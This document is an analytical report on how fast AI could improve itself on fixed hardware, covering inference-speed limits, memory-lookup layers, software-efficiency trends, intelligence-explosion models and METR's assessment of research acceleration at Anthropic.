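| Chips | No delay | 10 microseconds per exchange | 1 microsecond per exchange |
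|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 640 | 316 | 581 |
| 64 | 5,120 | 557 | 2,814 |
| 512 | 40,960 | 616 | 5,423 |

If each exchange between chips takes 10 microseconds, eight chips spend more time on exchanges than on reading from memory, and adding chips cannot raise the speed above 625 steps per second. At 1 microsecond, the limit is 6,250. Larger setups would do worse in practice, because exchanges among more chips usually take longer. Kozyrakis (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, likewise concludes that exchanges must take about a microsecond, or the extra bandwidth is wasted. He finds that hardware designs can easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second for one user, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms. More hardware can therefore make a single copy perhaps tens of times faster, but not thousands of times.

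### Can storage replace compute?

The best evidence comes from models that do the same amount of calculation but have different amounts of memory. In an early example, *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), a 12-layer model with a large searchable memory beat a 24-layer model and ran twice as fast. The model learned the memory's keys and values in training and read only the few that best matched the current text. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) enlarged this kind of memory to several million entries.

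DeepSeek's Engram is simpler. It converts the last two or three tokens into row numbers in a huge table and reads those rows. The model learns how much weight to give them. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that each used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

| | Ordinary | Mixture of experts | With Engram | With larger Engram |
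|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 4.1 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.5 |
| In the lookup table (billions) | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| Loss on new text | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |

The biggest gain came from the mixture of experts. With 6.5 times the parameters and the same amount of calculation per token, the mathematics score nearly doubled. Besides storing facts, the extra blocks evidently give the model more specialized ways to process a token. For the same fall in loss, an ordinary model would need about 5 times the training compute by Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, or about 14 times by the corrected Chinchilla formula. These figures are rough because both laws were fitted to other data, but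 memory clearly replaced a good deal of compute here.

Moving some of the parameters into a lookup table helped a little more. Surprisingly, it improved reasoning more than recall of facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that a model normally uses its first few layers to recognize names and common phrases. When a table did this instead, the model's fifth layer resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without one, which left more layers for harder work.

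But the table can't replace reasoning. Smaller test models did best when the table held 20% to 25% of the parameters not used for each token. At about 60%, they did no better than models without a table. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a finished model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. This is a crude test, because switching off part of a trained model also disrupts it in other ways, but it suggests that the table mostly held facts.

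The last two columns of the comparison come closest to isolating the effect of storage. Tripling the table improved the reasoning score slightly, left mathematics unchanged and lowered the coding score. By the same two scaling laws, the fall in loss is equivalent to using about 15% to 40% more training compute, which gives an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, a laboratory would need a table 32 times as large to match a doubling of training compute. The returns might be better with more training, since the larger model's lead was still growing when its training ended.

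Even with weak returns, a larger table can be worthwhile because it doesn't need scarce accelerator memory. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a server can fetch the rows from its ordinary memory before the model needs them. Cheng and colleagues added a table with 100 billion parameters this way and slowed the model by less than 3%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in such tables, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes a similar design in a Qwen model.

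## How far can an AI improve itself on fixed hardware?

A laboratory with no way to get more chips or memory could still improve its models through better software. If AI did all of its research, the laboratory might make more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, in one year. It is much less certain that progress would then keep speeding up. AI probably doesn't yet help research enough to cause that, but the estimates depend on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

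### How fast does software improve?

Software here means everything that goes into an AI system besides hardware, including the design of the network, the training method, the data and the tools around the finished model. If a new method cuts a training run from 100 days to 50 with the same result, the laboratory can stop early or use all 100 days to train a model with twice the effective compute. Better software for running models lets the same chips run more copies.

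The standard figure for language models comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was wide, at 5 to 14 months. Eth and Davidson compare this with older OpenAI results, which found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition and every four months in the board game Go.

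Ho's study covers pretraining only. Eth and Davidson note that a single improvement after pretraining, such as better prompting or fine-tuning, often raises performance in a particular field as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. Estimates for the whole process are therefore higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold a year (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) and tenfold a year (Ho, 2026). Over three years, a threefold yearly gain multiplies efficiency by 27 and a tenfold gain by 1,000. The tenfold figure is hard to check because compute data for recent models are scarce.

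Some of these gains may also depend on growing hardware, since Gundlach and colleagues found faster progress at large scale (2.5-fold a year) than at small scale (1.5-fold). Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising efficiency further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

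Laboratories may have found methods for large training runs because they kept buying larger clusters. If their hardware stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for methods that suit the chips they have, as university groups with small budgets already do. The past rate of improvement for small runs could then understate what is possible on fixed hardware.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

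A system that has doubled its efficiency must gain twice as much efficiency each month to keep improving at the same percentage rate. With hardware and staff unchanged, that rate therefore rises only if a 1% increase in efficiency raises the monthly gain by more than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues include two effects of higher efficiency on later improvements. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, whoever does the research. Better software also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Here research effort means human work, AI work and experiment compute combined. Writing *e* for an elasticity, the condition is

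*e*(improvement, efficiency) + *e*(improvement, effort) × *e*(effort, capability) × *e*(capability, efficiency) > 1

In industries such as farming and semiconductors, the first term on its own is well below 1, so steady progress has taken more and more research. Subtracting that term from both sides and dividing by 1 − *e*(improvement, efficiency) gives

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

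The return to research is *e*(improvement, effort) divided by 1 − *e*(improvement, efficiency). If it equals 1, a laboratory that permanently raises its research effort by 1% eventually has software that is 1% more efficient than it would otherwise have been. For example, elasticities of 0.6 for effort and 0.4 for existing efficiency give a return of 0.6/(1 − 0.4) = 1.

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. They use Ho's 2024 figure for efficiency and base the figure for effort on estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

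The response of capability to efficiency is the slope of 6.5 from the comparison of models, assuming that a 1% gain in efficiency helps as much as 1% more training compute. The response of research effort to capability must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

At exactly that level, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points, which raise research effort by 1%, which brings another 1% gain in efficiency. If each point raised research effort by 20%, each gain would lead to one 1.3 times as large. At 9%, each gain would lead to one about 0.6 times as large, so the gains would shrink with each round, but together they would still turn an initial 1% into almost 2.5%.

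### How strong is the loop today?

The 9% is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual response. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Crossing the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

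The fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point. Faster engineering also doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because engineering is only part of the work. But the response seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the next point may add more than the average since early 2025.

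The 15% threshold is also uncertain. The table shows how it changes with the rate of software progress, assuming research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (pretraining, 2024 estimate) | 1.0 | 15% |
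| 3.5 times (whole process, 2025 estimate) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (whole process, 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, 9% would already be enough. But research effort has probably more than tripled each year since coding agents arrived, which would lower the return. The gentler slope from the Llama models would also raise the last row from 7% to about 12%. The loop is therefore probably still below the threshold, though it may be close.

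The calculation also leaves out software that makes models cheaper to run, which lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. Those researchers can then look for further savings. In principle, this extra loop could push the total above 1 even if the training loop alone would not. Cunningham and colleagues think the extra loop is weak at present, based on a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found some cheap improvements but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People working on the same problem kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

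### What if AI did all the research?

Eth and Davidson consider a later stage, when AI can do everything that a laboratory's researchers do. They use the term "software intelligence explosion" for software then improving faster and faster on fixed hardware. Their test uses *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Because AI does the research, doubling software quality also doubles the research workforce. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. They think *r* is probably above 1, because AI software has likely improved faster than the number of researchers has grown.

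Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates what would happen next. At the start, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system is as able as the human and works 30 times as fast. This 900-fold increase in labour makes software improve only about 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32, because experiments still need compute and adding more researchers in parallel has diminishing returns.

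To estimate *r*, Davidson and Houlden began with computer vision, which has the best data, and made a series of adjustments.

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the greater capability that efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Allow for experiment compute that no longer grows | 3 |
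| Allow for researchers no longer getting larger machines to design for | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are guesses. Forethought assumes in the second step that training a model with twice the effective compute is as useful as doubling the number of copies twice. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings instead of 2, which would lower the final *r* to about 1.0, the threshold. The simulations use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*.

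Each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before, where *p* describes how much extra labour speeds up research. With *p* at its middle value of 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, 14% less if *r* is 3.6, and 37% more if *r* is 0.4.

Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. A year of progress here means a tenfold increase in effective compute, roughly the recent annual pace from hardware and software combined. The simulations assume software provides half of this progress, so three years of progress without new chips requires six years' worth of software improvement.

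The initial jump in speed explains most of this result. If software improved at a constant rate after the jump, making three years of progress in one year would require a sixfold speed-up, and making ten years of progress would require a twentyfold one. Under Forethought's range of 2 to 32, the chances of those speed-ups are about 60% and 17%, nearly the same as in the full simulations. Runs in which feedback accelerates progress roughly cancel out runs in which progress slows down. The results therefore depend less on whether *r* exceeds 1 than on how much abundant labour speeds up research when compute is limited.

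The simulation probably overestimates how many easy improvements remain at the start, since weaker AI would have found some of them before full automation. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI takes over research gradually, with broadly similar results. All these figures assume full automation happens. In a METR forecasting study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

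### How long does each round take?

An AI that finds a better training method gains nothing from it until someone trains a new model, which can take months. Eth and Davidson think efficiency gains could gradually shorten training. For example, a fourfold gain would let a laboratory halve a run's length and still double its effective compute. Part of every software improvement then saves time instead of increasing capability.

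Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold much like Cunningham and colleagues' and shows how the length of a round limits the speed of self-improvement. Even if research takes almost no time, each round can multiply an extra gain in capability only by the strength of the loop. With a strength of 1.2 and six-month rounds, the gain takes nearly two years to double. A laboratory could therefore be above the threshold for some time before anyone noticed an acceleration.

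In some simple models, an AI's capability heads towards infinity at a fixed date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this is impossible unless the time per round of self-improvement rapidly approaches zero. Even if it doesn't, growth can still be faster than exponential, so the result rules out only the most extreme scenarios.

### How far is software from its limits?

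Gains on fixed hardware must have a limit, since no software could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist. In a Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden estimate the remaining room for improvement by comparing AI with people. A human brain does roughly 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. If the first AI that can fully automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns about 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Because these figures are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden put the gap at a factor of 10^2 to 10^6.

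Davidson and Houlden then estimate how much better than a person a learning system could be. An AI could learn from far more material than anyone can take in during a lifetime, which they count as a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. Spending all its time on relevant material might be worth 3 to 10 times, and better-prepared material 3 to 300 times. They also include gains from avoiding the brain's physical constraints, from better learning algorithms and from direct communication between copies. Multiplied together, these gains come to 10^4 to 10^14. They lower the upper end to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. The total room for improvement is then a factor of 10^6 to 10^16.

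This is probably the weakest part of the model. Even the low end is a millionfold gain, while the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019. The human figure also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, which an AI may have to learn from data. Human learning makes the first few steps plausible, but there is no comparable evidence for gains beyond human efficiency.

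A distant limit also affects progress long before software reaches it. In the simulations, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. Software keeps improving after that, but more and more slowly.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which the loop sustains itself at a strength of 1, so his estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Their value of 9% for the rise in research productivity per ECI point gives a strength of about 0.6. With their other two values unchanged, Naam's range implies a rise of 1.5% to 3% per point. Over the 16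 points since early 2025, that would multiply research productivity by 1.3 to 1.6, which is much closer to METR's survey than to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a way to estimate the strength of the loop from spending. If a laboratory spends its money well, the response of research effort to capability equals γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Here γ is their exponent for the value of capability relative to the number of copies. With a return to research of 1 and their values of γ, the strength of the loop is between one and two times that share. A share of 10% would give 0.1 to 0.2, the same as Naam's range. Laboratories don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low.

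Naam also points to how little research AI completes alone. In OpenAI's data for the first seven months of 2026, its models finished without help only 86% of the tasks that take a person under 15 minutes. Anthropic reported that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of its research tasks but completed none entirely by itself. These figures are good evidence that full automation had not arrived, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, since a model can save researchers a lot of time while still needing their help. In a later study of Anthropic, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of a recent acceleration there.

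Much of the gap between Naam's and Forethought's estimates arises because they describe different stages of automation. Naam estimates the loop today, when people still do much of the research and AI takes up a limited share of spending. Forethought's Davidson and Houlden start after AI has replaced all the researchers, and assume that intellectual work and experiment compute then each account for half of software progress. Putting a share of one half into Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a loop strength of 0.5 to 1 if the return to research is 1, and about 1 to 2 if software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Forethought's middle estimate of 1.2 is in the second range. The loop could therefore be weak today and still become self-sustaining after full automation, but only if the return to research is fairly high.

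In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Eth, Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, are more optimistic about extra research labour. They assume that doubling the labour speeds up progress 2.6 times, as Naam notes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. If better software increases the AI workforce in proportion, progress would accelerate unless each doubling of software made further progress more than 2.6 times as hard. With Forethought's middle value of *p*, doubling the labour speeds up progress only 1.23 times. A model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also gives reason for caution, as it suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

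Estimates for a single laboratory can also leave out gains that spread between laboratories. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold even if each one is below it. Suppose that in each of two laboratories, each gain leads to 0.6 times as much further gain in that laboratory and 0.5 times as much in the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because each gain leads to a total of 1.1 times as much further gain. Secrecy would weaken this effect, while published research and staff who change employers would strengthen it.

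### Short spurts and narrow gains

Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down again. AI will probably improve some parts of training much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how the neglected parts then limit the overall gain. Suppose two necessary steps each take half of the compute in a training run. If AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of a thousand, the run still needs just over half the original compute, so overall efficiency only doubles. Some kinds of improvement are also limited in size. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's arithmetic capacity can get at most twice as fast.

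Such a spurt could still matter a great deal if it lasted several doublings. It might also restart, because a new kind of AI model would offer new easy improvements. In Burtsev's model, the loop weakens as researchers near the limit of one approach, and a major scientific advance can strengthen it again.

Alternatively, AI might improve rapidly at tasks with checkable answers and much more slowly at others. The feedback loop requires only the abilities that help find better algorithms, and many of those are easy to check. According to Transformer, people who expect fast progress also say that the laboratories already employ the experts needed to automate AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could have little effect on economic growth.

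The two kinds of ability might not stay separate for long. An AI that is very good at optimizing algorithms could find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while they work. That would help most in fields where training data are scarce and answers are hard to check.

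## How much does AI research depend on compute for experiments?

AI can make ideas and code easy to produce, but testing an idea still takes compute. If compute is fixed, an unlimited supply of AI researchers might only double the pace of research, or might speed it up with no fixed limit, depending on how well good judgement can replace test runs. The best real example is Anthropic, where progress has sped up a lot since late 2025, and extra compute for experiments may explain a good part of the speedup.

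### Why ideas need test runs

No theory reliably predicts how a change in training will affect a network with billions of parameters, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare them. Most of the ideas they test this way fail. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest on which METR tested AI agents, volunteers took 82 steps to cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

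A single test run can also mislead. In METR's test, the apparent gains made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. If the results of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1%, it takes eight runs with each method to show that a 1% improvement is real (a difference of two standard errors), and 32 runs with each to show the same for a 0.5% improvement. Tests therefore need more compute as the remaining improvements get smaller.

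Some ideas seem useless when tested on small models. Multi-query attention, a 2019 method, reduces the memory a model needs for the keys and values of its context. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that researchers first tested it mainly on models too small to run short of memory, and saw little benefit. It became important as models grew. A few changes of this kind may account for much of the measured progress in software, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

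Experiments took an estimated 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Halving the compute used for experiments would have freed enough for a final training run 5.5 times as large. Epoch AI's less detailed figures for Anthropic, Minimax and Z.ai divide spending into research compute, other compute and staff, without separating experiments from final runs.

### How fixed compute limits the pace

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is

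pace of software progress = [*w* × compute^*ρ* + (1 − *w*) × labour^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Compute here means experiment compute, and labour includes work by AI. Both start at 1, so the pace also starts at 1. The weight *w* sets how much compute matters at the start, and the exponent *ρ* sets how easily one input replaces the other. If *ρ* is negative and compute stays at 1, labour^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace approaches a ceiling of *w*^(1/*ρ*). With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(−1/*ρ*), which is 2^5 = 32 times the starting pace when *ρ* is −0.2.

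| Exponent *ρ* | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

An exponent of −1 fits a project that spends half its time waiting for results, so even infinitely fast thinking would only double its pace. At an exponent of 0, the formula becomes labour^0.5 × compute^0.5, so adding labour can increase the pace without limit even if compute stays fixed.

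The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. With *ρ* at −0.2, raising that weight from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 6, and reducing it to 0.3 raises the ceiling to about 410. These ceilings apply only to the pace of progress at a given moment. If ideas get harder to find, progress can slow again even with unlimited labour.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives estimates of *ρ* for other industries that range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, that range gives ceilings from about 2 to 100. The estimate for American manufacturing, roughly −0.4, gives a ceiling of about 6. Epoch AI researchers used the manufacturing figure to argue that a feedback loop on fixed hardware would die out before software became ten times as efficient. But manufacturing is a poor model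 for AI research, and there is very little data on AI research itself.

### What four laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour and compute replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using the years 2014 to 2024. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution (*σ*), is the percentage rise in compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either one holds research back.

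If researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute, a cost-conscious laboratory at *σ* = 1 uses ten times as much compute per researcher and keeps the same split of spending between the two. At *σ* = 0.5, it uses only about three times as much compute per researcher, because compute can't replace researchers as easily.

Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. They then fitted two versions of the model:

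| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers need | Calculation for tests of any size | Tests that keep pace with the largest models |
| Change in its price relative to wages | Fell sharply | Rose |
| Estimated *σ* | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Effect of much more labour on fixed compute | Research keeps speeding up | Almost no gain |

In both versions, the share of spending that went to wages fell. When the input is compute, which got cheaper, laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as they would if compute could replace researchers. When the input is near-frontier experiments, the price rose, because the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Laboratories still spent a rising share on these experiments, so they evidently found them hard to replace. The estimated elasticity of substitution in this second version is negative,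 which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Random error doesn't explain the disagreement. With the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report for each estimate, the 95% interval is about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version, and its upper limit is only about 0.7 for the second. How much AI research depends on compute for experiments therefore depends on which version describes research better.

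Neither estimate has good enough data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute, the ratio was nine to one. An error of the same factor every year would not change either estimate of *σ*, but a ratio that changed over time would. The assumption is a bigger problem for the second version because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company and year, so the data can't show how laboratories responded when they could run more or fewer.

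The first version has a different weakness, which is that its result changes completely when training compute is taken into account. That shouldn't happen if the version is right. Laboratories were buying more chips in those years because bigger models worked better, but chips were also getting cheaper, so the first version may wrongly count those purchases as substitution toward cheaper chips. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. If the second is right, progress on fixed hardware could keep accelerating only if ideas became so much easier to find that even a constant research effort would produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

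### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson thinks that compute limits AI research less than it limits manufacturing. He argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that better algorithms make more experiments possible. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability.

A sceptic can answer that researchers need tests close to the size of the largest models, and those models grow too. Davidson replies that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms didn't improve more slowly. This is good evidence against the extreme case, in which more labour adds nothing without more large experiments. It is weaker evidence about a single leading laboratory, whose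 share of the world's AI compute may have grown.

AI researchers could also design tests that use less compute. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from runs with a thousandth of the compute of its largest model, it can do a thousand tests with the compute of one full-sized run. It could also stop bad runs early. If nine ideas in ten fail and the failures become obvious after a tenth of a run, stopping them there cuts the average compute per test to 19% of a full run, so the same chips can test about five times as many ideas.

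Better judgement about which ideas to test could help more, but if one idea in ten works, even perfect judgement yields at most ten times as many successes from the same number of runs. This gain overlaps with the gain from stopping bad runs early, because a laboratory that tests only good ideas has no bad runs to stop. To go further, AI would need more valuable ideas, or smaller tests that still give the right answer. Small tests can mislead, as they did with multi-query attention, and Khatri and colleagues found reinforcement learning methods that looked better in short runs but had lower maximum performance.

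Some improvements need hardly any training runs. For example, a short timing test can show whether a program does the same calculation faster. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1%. Davidson also lists better data and better tools around a finished model. He argues that the standard formula wrongly treats research as if every part of it had to succeed, when a laboratory needs only one approach that works. That seems right for the next few gains, but over a longer period the approaches that use little compute may run out first.

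He also objects that the industrial estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. He adds that they measure the effect of more workers but not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they suggest that better researchers could make progress much faster with the same chips.

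Long-run estimates of *ρ* also tend to be closer to zero than short-run ones. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that firms eventually find ways of working that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganize research in days or weeks. The thinking might be done that quickly, but testing a new way of doing research would itself require experiments.

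Davidson considers a ceiling below ten implausible and puts *ρ* most likely between −0.2 and 0, based largely on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. The choice within that range makes little difference when labour is 10 times the human contribution. At 1,000 times, progress is 10 times as fast if *ρ* is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0, which is a large difference for a one-year forecast, though Davidson thinks the choice matters little even there. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

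Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that having less compute makes experiments harder to run. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. But companies with few chips can also learn from stronger models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Their progress therefore doesn't show how well they could do with their own experiments alone.

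### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a laboratory comes from METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, which ended in October 2026. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's findings at length. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

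That interval doesn't include all the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

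METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. This is consistent with the timing of Claude's growing role at Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude led less than 1% of the company's measured research and development work in February 2026 and 26% by August, when about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

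Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% because of Anthropic's redactions. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

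In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR calls such reports hard to interpret. People may compare how long a particular task takes with and without AI, and forget the hours they spend waiting for a training run.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but its view of the various bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. The published summary of its data mentions training compute in many areas and spending on AI agents, but doesn't mention experiment compute separately.

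### How much credit should compute get?

METR ruled out only training compute as a cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

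If the production function has *ρ* = 0 and a weight of 0.45 on compute, it has no ceiling. Ten times the labour alone then gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress. Ten times the compute alone gives about 2.8 times the progress, and ten times both gives ten times.

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. They produce more ideas worth testing, so each extra chip-hour adds 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as much progress as before. If the price of compute hasn't changed, the laboratory should keep buying until the gain from another chip-hour falls back to its old level. In the formula, that happens when experiment compute has also grown fourfold. Progress is then four times as fast, and on a logarithmic scale labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. If METR's 80% is the joint effect of the two, AI's own share is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, and compute's is 36%.

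Tadepalli is arguing about what Anthropic had good reason to do, and doesn't have its figures for experiment compute. Part of the argument holds under any formula in which doubling both inputs doubles progress. The value of an extra chip-hour then depends only on the ratio of labour to compute, so the laboratory should still increase the two at the same rate. But AI's share stays below half only if the exponent on labour is below 0.625, and nobody has measured that exponent at Anthropic. A company that divides its budget well between the two inputs spends on each in proportion to its exponent, so Anthropic's accounts could help to estimate the exponent on labour, but Epoch AI couldn't separate the company's staff costs from its other spending.

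The price of compute is a more serious problem. A laboratory short of chips has to take them from customers or from the next training run, and each further transfer costs it more. Adding this to the formula raises AI's share quickly:

| Rise in the cost of extra compute when experiment compute doubles | Growth in compute if labour grows fourfold | AI's share of the total acceleration |
|---|---|---|
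| None | 4 times | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8 times | 50% |
| 41% | 2.1 times | 56% |
| 100% | 1.6 times | 62% |

So a fairly small rise in costs would bring AI's share to half. Tadepalli's qualitative point still looks right, since compute keeps a substantial share in every row, but his claim that AI deserves less than half is much less certain.

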